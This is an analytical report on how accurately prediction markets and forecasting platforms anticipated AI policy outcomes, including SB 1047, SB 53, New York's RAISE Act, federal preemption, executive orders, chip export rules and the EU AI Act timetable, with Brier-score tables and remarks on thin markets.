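Basing the forecast only on AI bills would have made it worse. Newsom signed 18 AI bills in 2024, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, so he had no general objection to them. The next year he signed eight and vetoed three, as MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports. That is a veto rate of 27%, but with so few bills the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 61%. The 15% was a sensible starting point for SB 1047, but forecasters needed to adjust it, as traders had done by 20 September.

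### SB 53, a bill built on the governor's own report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report the next June recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener wrote SB 53 around those recommendations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

Wiener also dropped the most controversial part of SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. In late August 2025 he was still negotiating with technology companies and trying to win Newsom over, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported. A late amendment then removed the audit requirement, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the case for signing looked strong on paper. Still, a second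 attempt did not guarantee a signature, since Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, according to CalMatters. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The closest market, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, was broader than the bill, since any new state law mainly about AI safety would have resolved it "yes". The price was 51% in January, 47% at some point before July, and 52% somewhat later. In January the experts had not yet reported, so traders didn't know that the bill would be based on the governor's own report and would drop its most disputed parts. The later prices look too low for such a bill, though hardly anyone was trading by then.

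### The RAISE Act, a bill that changed on the governor's desk

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. In *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, MultiState expected a lobbying campaign like the one against SB 1047. That bill had been vetoed, and it was then the only one in the narrowest reference class, major AI safety bills that had reached a governor.

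Forecasters were doubtful at first. A Manifold market on whether New York would get an AI safety bill in 2025 was at 25% in January and 24% some time before July. It later rose to 63%, most likely after the vote in June. A more specific market, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, had the following prices for "has become law". The first price is from an undated copy of the page that seems to come from the summer.

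| When | Price | Traders so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probably summer 2025 | 63% | 19 |
| Before 6 December | 70% | 26 |
| 8 December | 80% | not known |
| Between 11 and 19 December | 43% | 32 |

The price for 8 December comes from *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post by a supporter of the bill trying to predict what Hochul would do. In August she spoke of "seeking a balance". In September she said it was hard for companies when states had different rules, then added that many companies should be adopting such controls anyway. The legislature normally sends a bill to the governor only when she asks for it, and Hochul did not receive this one until 9 December. The writer took the delay as a sign of controversy but couldn't tell what it meant for the bill. Hochul might have wanted to sign during the holidays, when opponents would protest less, or might have been holding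 out for concessions.

New York governors can also agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature amends it, through "chapter amendments". Hochul had done this more than any predecessor, but sources differ on whether she did it to one bill in seven or one in three. Even a careful forecaster was therefore unsure of the base rate for amendments, and had no figure for how often the changes were substantial.

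On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had crossed out the RAISE Act and replaced it with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53. The creator of the Manifold market had written in the rules that a weakened bill would still count but a "fundamentally different" one would not. He then announced that such a copy would not count, and the market's probability fell to 43%.

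The price could have fallen that far even if traders still expected Hochul to sign. If they thought a signature 80% likely, a price of 43% would imply a 46% chance that the signed text would be too different to count. But under the rules as summarised on the page, a copy of SB 53 would resolve the market as "not approved by the legislature", and that answer stood at only 0.9%, while "approved by the legislature but has not become law" stood at 57%. Either traders did expect a veto, or they had understood the rule differently. A second market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, depended only on whether Hochul would sign the bill by the end of the year. It also fell, from 80% on 8 December to 49% in mid-December, which suggests that some of the new doubt was about the signature itself.

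Hochul signed the act on 19 December (New York Law Journal, 2025). The sponsors had won back stronger rules on reporting incidents, so it was not quite a copy of SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the remaining differences as minor but meaningful and the convergence as overwhelming. When the final text came out in January, the market's creator gave both versions to Claude and ChatGPT and asked whether they were still the same bill. Both answered yes, and the market resolved as "has become law" on 9 January.

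### What thin markets can show

Most markets on these bills were thin, meaning that few people traded in them and little money was at stake. In a thin market, one trader can move the price a long way, and the price can also sit unchanged for months because nobody is looking at it.

| Market | Traders | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, SB 1047 | 519 | $554,000 |
| Manifold, Newsom's action on SB 1047 (to 20 September) | 35 | Ṁ23,000 |
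| Manifold, any California AI safety bill in 2025 | 17 | Ṁ5,700 |
| Manifold, status of the RAISE Act | 37 | Ṁ140,000 |
| Manifold, RAISE Act becomes law | 30 | Ṁ52,000 |

Manifold users trade in play money called mana (Ṁ), and each new user starts with Ṁ1,000. When the California market stood at 52%, its total volume since opening was Ṁ1,307, of which only Ṁ210 had been traded since January, when the price was 51%. With so little trading, the 52% price is not good evidence that informed people had weighed the news about SB 53 and still found the question a toss-up.

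In the smaller RAISE market, one trader pushed the price down without any news about the bill. He said he was going through inactive markets and lowering the price of events that had not happened yet as their deadlines approached. Another trader asked whether something had happened, bought Ṁ2,000 of "yes" and told him that Hochul was expected to decide around Christmas. Someone who saw only the price chart could easily have thought the drop reflected a political development.

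The creator of the larger market was also one of its bigger traders. He sold Ṁ9,710 of "yes" around the time he clarified the rules on 11 December, and later sold Ṁ18,235 of "no" so that he would have no stake in the market's resolution. He was open about this, but in a market with 37 traders, one person's views and rulings have a lot of influence.

Polymarket's SB 1047 market was much larger, but its volume overstates how much people bet on Newsom's decision because the market stayed open after his veto in case the legislature overrode it. The last 25 trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, all put the chance of enactment at 0.1% or 0.2%. By then the question was settled, and traders betting against enactment could gain only a fraction of a cent per share. A search of Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt for the post on Hochul found no real-money market on the RAISE Act.

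Thin markets still show which way opinion moved and roughly when, but small differences between their prices mean little. Agreement between markets on the same site also adds little, because the same people can trade in all of them and will bring the prices into line. The four Manifold prices for SB 1047, which ranged from 23% to 26%, are therefore closer to one forecast than to four.

Forecasts can also change sharply on sites without betting. On Good Judgment Open's question *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), the crowd's forecast rose from about 31% to 58.8% in a day.

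### Scoring the forecasts at comparable stages

The table gives each forecast of enactment and its Brier score. The SB 53 forecast covers any California AI safety law, and the first RAISE Act forecast covers any New York AI safety bill. The table omits Illinois's SB 315 for lack of a dated market price.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January of the year of decision | – | 51%: 0.24 | 25%: 0.56 |
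| After passage, weeks or months before the decision | 57%: 0.32 | – | 63%: 0.14 |
| 9 to 11 days before the decision | 23%: 0.05 | – | 80%: 0.04 |
| Last 8 days | – | – | 43%: 0.32 |

The forecasts made 9 to 11 days ahead for SB 1047 and RAISE were both good. For SB 1047, the 23% forecast was far better than one based on Newsom's usual veto rate, which would have scored 0.72. But a forecast based on that rate would have scored 0.02 on SB 53, better than any market price in the table. The RAISE forecast got much worse in the final week, even though traders had more information.

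Four bills are too few to show whether the markets forecast well. The two forecasts made 9 to 11 days ahead gave a 77% chance of a veto and an 80% chance of a signature. If those probabilities were exactly right, the chance that both forecasts would favor the correct outcome was 0.77 × 0.80, or 62%. If each outcome was a coin flip, the chance was 25%. This result is therefore only about two and a half times as likely if the markets' probabilities were right as if the outcomes were coin flips.

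Four outcomes are also too few to reliably estimate how often governors sign such bills. Three of the four became law, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the underlying rate. If each bill had an 85% chance of approval, at least one of the four would be vetoed 48% of the time, so the veto of SB 1047 does not show that the ordinary base rate was wrong. The bills were also not independent, because Wiener designed SB 53 to avoid another veto and Hochul then borrowed SB 53's text. A larger sample would have to include controversial bills on other subjects that reached a governor.

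### Why the last step is hard to forecast

Nine supporters of SB 1047 in either chamber would have had to withhold their votes to defeat it, since a bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The governor could veto it alone. Legislators also have a record of committee votes and earlier roll calls, which statistical models of bill passage are trained on. A governor's record contains only vetoes and signatures on other bills, along with remarks that are often meant to keep both sides hopeful.

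Most of the important bargaining happens in private. According to Astral Codex Ten, Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors, lobbied against SB 1047. Its sources, anonymous supporters of the bill, could only guess how much his lobbying mattered. In New York, the public learned of Hochul's rewrite because people who had seen the document talked to Axios. Until then, traders who put the bill at 80% were missing the most important fact about it. A governor also has good reason to wait, because she has more leverage in negotiations while she can still refuse to sign. Newsom acted a day before his deadline, and so did Hochul if the post on the RAISE Act counted her ten days correctly.

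Finally, the bill can change. The creator of Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* ruled in advance that a version so "gutted" that it did essentially nothing would not count.

Traders in another market, Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*, argued over how an amendment affected the bill's "kill switch" requirement and whether it changed what they were betting on.

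In New York the difference was larger. The RAISE Act as passed allowed penalties of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 penalises developers only for breaking their own safety plans. A forecaster could be right that Hochul would sign and still badly misjudge what companies would have to do. A question about one provision, such as the size of the penalties, would have avoided the dispute over whether RAISE was still the same bill. But it would have been harder to answer, because the answer depended on how Hochul's negotiations with the sponsors would end.

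## US federal action on AI: bills in Congress and executive orders

Congress could override the state laws on frontier AI by passing a federal law that displaces them, which is called preemption. Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to free AI companies from state rules through both legislation and executive orders. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, while an executive order needs only the president's signature but cannot cancel a state law. Trump signed an order against state AI laws just over five months after the Senate first rejected preemption, but Congress had still passed no preemption law by early December 2026.

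### Three attempts at preemption in Congress

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Its supporters put it in a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. Senators could not filibuster the bill because Congress was using reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits provisions with little connection to the budget. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) notes a debate about whether this limit applied to the moratorium. A five-year compromise then failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

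The moratorium was one provision in a bill that the president's party was determined to pass, and one chamber had already approved it. A forecaster therefore could not simply have applied the 2.5% rate at which AI bills in Congress become law. Forty days after that approval, all but one of the senators who voted opposed the moratorium.

The last forecasts for the moratorium were 3% on Good Judgment Open, 1% in Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* and 0.1% in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). As with SB 1047, these forecasts include updates made after the decision. Metaculus opened its question only the day before the vote.

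The Manifold market, with 100 traders, is more useful as a record of how its question changed. Senators were discussing a weaker version that would penalise states financially instead of forbidding them to regulate. On 16 June the market's creator ruled that a penalty would count only if it was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI. On 27 June he added that $500 million per state would be too little, that $40 billion might be enough, and that he would probably cancel the market if the result was ambiguous. On Good Judgment Open, any moratorium tied to federal funding would have counted, so the same Senate text could have resolved "yes" there and "no" on Manifold.

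Republicans made a second attempt in November 2025, again circulating preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, but the bill went through in December without it.

On 24 November 2025, while that effort was still under way, Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* was priced at 38%. The deadline, the end of the current Congress, was just over 13 months away. A law would count even if it overrode only some kinds of state AI rules or merely penalised states for having them. By 24 March 2026 the price had fallen to 24%. Only six people had traded by the first date and 13 by the second.

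Another small market had a much later deadline but stricter criteria. In mid-December 2025, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* gave a 34% chance that a moratorium on most kinds of state AI regulation would be in force at some point before 2030, or about 10% a year if spread evenly over four years. The other market's looser criteria may explain part of the gap between 10% and 38%. The rest could easily be noise, since one market had five traders and the other had six.

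The third attempt was a draft bill released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

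Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Federal preemption of state AI laws was still in dispute at the end of November, when *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covered EPIC, which had contested every federal move towards preemption for a year. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect AI rules to keep differing between states, but think the new Congress could also produce a federal standard.

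### Markets on a federal AI safety law

Polymarket opened one market on whether an "AI safety bill" would become federal law in 2025 and another for 2026. A law would count if, for example, it prohibited certain AI systems, restricted how developers train them, or barred their use in certain applications. The 2025 market had 499 traders and $110,000 in trading volume, according to Struct, and resolved "no".

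Congress did pass one AI-related law that year. The TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The background section of RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* excluded the law because it regulates what people publish, not AI systems. A forecast that nothing would pass was therefore right for laws that regulate AI systems, but not for all laws that mention AI.

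The price of Polymarket's 2026 market, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, moved a great deal on very little trading. Orrery's page of the same name showed it at 27% on 25 April, up ten points in a week, with no trades in the previous 24 hours. Polymarket had it at 30% on 16 May, and two days later it fell to 23% on about $150 in trades, by Orrery's count. By 3 June it was at 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*.

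The market's total volume was $98,190 on 16 May and about $99,000 on 3 June. If both sites count volume in the same way, the price fell from 30% to 9% on roughly $1,000 of trading. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of AI models, which may have made a binding law look less likely. One or two traders could also have caused the fall.

### Did anyone beat "nothing passes"?

The table gives each forecast's Brier score if Congress passes no qualifying law. That was the result for the 2025 questions. The other questions stay open for a few more weeks, so their scores are provisional.

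| Question | Forecast made | Chance of a law | Brier score if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law regulating AI in 2025 (RAND) | June 2025 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Law regulating AI in 2025 (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Preemption by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 38% | 0.144 |
| Preemption by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 24% | 0.058 |
| AI regulation by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | March 2026 | 32% | 0.102 |
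| AI safety law in 2026 (Polymarket) | 16 May 2026 | 30% | 0.090 |
| AI safety law in 2026 (Polymarket) | 3 June 2026 | 9% | 0.008 |

The Metaculus figure comes from a list of related questions on Metaculus, and the Kalshi price comes from a listing on another trading site, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* RAND's forecast is the most impressive of these. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, its crowd already put the probability at about 1% on 6 June 2025, almost seven months before the deadline.

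A forecast of exactly 0% scores perfectly on events that never happen, but choosing it requires hindsight. A fairer benchmark is to forecast 5% every time, which scores 0.0025 on each event that doesn't happen. RAND's crowd beat this benchmark by 0.0024. All the market prices in the table did worse than the benchmark, and many individual lawyers and analysts may have too. In December 2025, however, the consultancy Capstone (2025) called it unlikely that Congress would pass any AI legislation in 2026, including preemption.

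The markets could still be the better guide over a longer period, since a single new law would greatly worsen the average score of anyone who always says 5%. That forecaster would score 0.9025 on a "yes" (lower is better), compared with 0.5625 for someone who always says 25%. On a "no", the scores are 0.0025 and 0.0625. Always saying 25% therefore gives the better average only if more than 15% of such events happen. The questions in the table overlap too much to show whether they do. One law could turn several of them to "yes" at once, and the same political deadlock has kept them all at "no".

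A more likely explanation for the high prices is that few people with an informed view were trading. The market on Polymarket had only about $12,500 of standing offers in April, too little to reward much research. The cost of tying up money does not explain the prices, since a trader who bought "no" at 70 cents on 16 May would earn 43% by the end of the year if no law passed.

### Executive orders announced in advance

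Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it "on day one", and the Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to repeal it. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* collects these statements and predictions by lawyers and analysts, several of whom expected a repeal on the first day or in the first month. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) began its report of the news with "As expected", and *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) said the repeal fulfilled a campaign promise.

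Forecasters did well on whether Biden's AI executive order would be revoked or changed. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) ended at 89%, for a Brier score of about 0.01. The question was easier than it might seem, because any revocation or material amendment before November 2028 would have counted. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) had a much earlier deadline of 1 May 2025, but it opened four days after the election, when the main uncertainty, who would be president, was already resolved.

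Public signals also preceded the order against state AI laws. After the Senate removed the moratorium, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell agencies to consider preemption to curb "burdensome" state rules, according to JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. After a draft of the order leaked in November, Capstone called an order likely. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

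The October prediction deserves the most credit because it came before the leak. It was right about the order but overstated what would follow. According to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court rather than banning them, and exempts laws on child safety, data centre permits and state purchasing. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the order a year later, so State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "Partial".

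In April 2026, the price in Manifold's *SOAI#10* implied an 82% chance that the report would count its own prediction as fulfilled, a more generous grade than it actually gave. The prediction's original wording required a court ruling that was very unlikely to come within a year. The market's title mentioned an "unconstitutional" order but left out the Supreme Court. One trader bought "yes", reasoning that the order was plainly aimed at state AI laws, whether or not it was technically unconstitutional. The market's rules also didn't provide for a grade other than "yes" or "no", such as the one the report gave.

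### An order that came, but without a requirement

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier AI models. Reports a month earlier had said that the White House was studying a system to vet new models before release. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* shows how traders used that news. The question was whether a new law or executive order in 2026 would impose at least one safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers, based on a model's general capabilities.

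One automated trader had put the chance at 12% in March. After the news, it asked a language model with web access for a new estimate, got 45%, and switched its bet from "no" to "yes" while the market price was about 31%. By 9 May the price had fallen to 26%.

The signals correctly indicated that an order was coming but overstated its force. Trump signed it on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the framework voluntary. The market's criteria call for a requirement, so the order does not meet them, although the automated trader had assumed that it would.

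The order's details also changed late. According to 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article on China's official military news site, an earlier version gave the government 90 days, some people in the industry pushed for 14, and the White House settled on 30. The signing slipped from late May to early June. A forecaster relying on the leaked version in May could have predicted the order's subject correctly but gotten its date and the number of days wrong.

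### Chip export rules

The Commerce Department has repeatedly changed the rules on exporting AI chips, which it can do without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, it published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of US products and leverage in deals with individual countries. In May, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Officials promised to replace it later, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025).

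That promise seems to have misled forecasters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered new controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) taking effect between May and December 2025. Only controls that applied broadly, rather than to a single country, counted, and none took effect in that period.

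| Date | Chance of new broad controls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2025 | about 55% | 0.30 |
| 31 July 2025 | about 56% | 0.31 |
| Early December 2025 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Final forecast | 5% | 0.003 |

The first two rows come from changes in the consensus that the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded for users' past forecasts. The crowd did worse than a coin flip for at least the first three months, and much of its later improvement came from the approaching deadline. The crowd had given a law regulating AI a 1% chance on the same platform, with the same end date. Forecasters knew that Congress would need many months and many votes, but an agency could have published a rule in any week.

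Past practice was also a weak guide, because a new administration with different aims was now making the decisions. The Biden administration had introduced major chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025, which would make another set within eight months look plausible. During 2025 the new administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for that market, then allowed them again, and in December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. None of these changes was relevant to RAND's question, because they concerned only one country.

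A January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), officials would review applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent US sales. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* adds that a third party in the United States must test the chips before export. In response, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would give Congress more control over such sales.

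The next rule to tighten export controls took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the January rule had drawn attention to remote users in third countries and required more disclosure about them. Officials' concern was therefore visible, but not whether or when they would restrict remote access. RAND's follow-up question on export controls would have missed the new rule, because the question covered only controls effective by 31 July and excluded those aimed at a single country.

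### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Early in March, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that prediction markets gave a 28% chance that the designation would last. Doubt was sensible because the defence secretary planned to keep using Claude for six months, which was hard to reconcile with its being a security threat, and had signed a similar contract with OpenAI.

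An appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

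Whether the markets were wrong therefore depends on which designation, which court and what date are meant, and the phrase "the designation sticks" doesn't specify any of these. For the designation that the appeals court upheld, a 28% forecast scores 0.52. If the California ruling was enough for the designation not to stick, the same forecast scores 0.08. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, so the ruling that upheld the designation may not be final.

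Forecasters also had no good base rate. They had to treat the case either as one about free speech, which the government often loses, or as one about national security, where judges tend to defer to the government. The two courts' rulings differed on much the same question.

### What a 93% price was about

A prediction market's title can differ greatly from its rules. Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* was priced at 93%, but a moratorium "anywhere in the United States" could count, so the price was not the probability of a nationwide halt to the construction of AI data centres. In its summary, Polymarket attributed the price to local measures, including an 18-month pause in Manitowoc County and a 60-day one in Durham, and said that a federal moratorium faced steep hurdles in Congress.

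Even statewide pauses were hard to pass. In April 2026 Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first one, a freeze on permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The veto mattered little to traders if a county's decision was enough to resolve their market.

It was also unclear whether a county's decision would count. The rules refer to a "bill" that is "passed into law" and name the US government as the main source for the result, which fits Congress better than a county board. Local pauses had already passed, so the market should have closed if they clearly counted, but Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* still listed it as active in June, with 260 traders. The last seven points of the price probably reflected doubt about how Polymarket would interpret its own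 rules.

Markets on federal AI law also have misleading titles. The table applies the published criteria of three such markets to four possible actions.

| Action | Preemption law (Manifold) | "AI regulation" law (Kalshi) | AI safety law or order (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft becomes law | Yes | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Law banning companion chatbots for children | No | Probably yes | No |
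| Law banning exports of AI software to one country | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Order of June 2026 on voluntary testing | No | No | No |

Kalshi's market on whether AI regulation becomes law could resolve "no" even if Congress required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies and suspended state AI laws for three years. The market's rules cover limits on creating, training, using or exporting products built on large language models, but do not mention audits.

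## The EU AI Act's timetable and the adoption of technical standards

The European Union publishes most of its AI policy dates years ahead, whereas forecasters of US policy had to guess when Congress, a governor or a federal agency might act. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the date when each group of rules starts to apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also set deadlines for the technical standards that help firms comply. Anyone can treat these dates as forecasts and score them.

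The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, have separate duties, which are stricter for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### The official dates, scored as forecasts

An official date has no range, so its CRPS is the distance between it and the actual date. The table gives this distance in months. The planned dates for 2024 come from Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), which set out the remaining steps just after the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024. The other planned dates come from the Act or the Commission.

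| Milestone | Planned date | Actual date | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal adoption of the Act | May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 0 |
| Publication in the EU's Official Journal | May 2024 | 12 July 2024 | 1 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 0 |
| Standards on ten subjects, first deadline | April 2025 | One of ten by 12 July 2026 | More than 14 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 May 2025 | July 2025 | 2 |
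| Rules for general-purpose AI apply | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 0 |
| Standards on ten subjects, second deadline | 31 August 2025 | One of ten by 12 July 2026 | More than 10 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in July 2026 | More than 5 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI become enforceable | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 0 |
| High-risk rules apply | 2 August 2026 | Now set for 2 December 2027 | 16 |

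The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after publication, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The March timeline had put this in May or June, and the first bans in December. The bans and the rules for general-purpose AI then began to apply on the dates set in the law, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules on AI models also became enforceable on schedule, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The guidelines were still in consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's tracker, *AI Act*.

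Four of the ten dates held and six did not. A forecaster who had given each date a 90% chance of holding would have a Brier score of (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 10, or 0.49, about twice the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50%. The ten results are not independent, though, because the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Three of the four dates that held were days on which rules took effect automatically. Only a new law could have stopped the bans from applying in February 2025, for example. Standards and codes of practice, by contrast, have to be written first. Of the six dates that depended on someone finishing a piece of work, only the Act's formal adoption held, and by then the institutions had already agreed on the text. A forecaster who gave 90% to the automatic dates and 10% to the others would have scored 0.17, though such a rule is easy to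 find in hindsight.

The code of practice shows how a planner can allow for delay. Under *Recital 179* of the Act, the code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the rules it explains would apply. It came out about two months late, but still before the rules applied in August. The standards had a much larger margin, with 15 months between their first deadline and the start of the high-risk rules, but delays used up all of it.

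### How a European standard is made

Regulators must presume that a firm following a harmonised standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists six steps in making a harmonised standard, starting with a formal request from the Commission. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, received the request for the AI Act and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its members come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and trade unions.

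When the committee has a draft, national standards bodies put it out for public comment, a step known as the enquiry. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies vote on the result. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after this citation.

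EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to complete all the steps. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a firm uses to develop, document and monitor its AI systems. The dates come mainly from the stage record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

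| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Drafting | October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 3 months |
| Work on comments, and vote | 11 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Publication by CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission's review, and citation | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

The whole process took nearly 41 months, and drafting took up about 70% of that time. A forecaster would therefore have learned much more from the start of the enquiry than from any later step.

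The last two rows also differ on when the first harmonised standard was published. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication and called it a harmonised standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, dates publication to October, when the Official Journal cited the standard. A forecasting question with a deadline of 31 August 2026 could have resolved either way unless its rules specified which of these dates counted.

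### Why the delays add up

The Commission and the standards committee set or projected dates for the standards at least four times. The table compares the time they allowed with the time that passed before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July 2026.

| Date set or projected | Time allowed | Time the first standard took |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, draft request | 26 months | 43 months |
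| May 2023, first request | 23 months | 38 months |
| June 2025, second request | 2 months | 13 months |
| September 2025, committee's projection | 9–15 months | 10 months |

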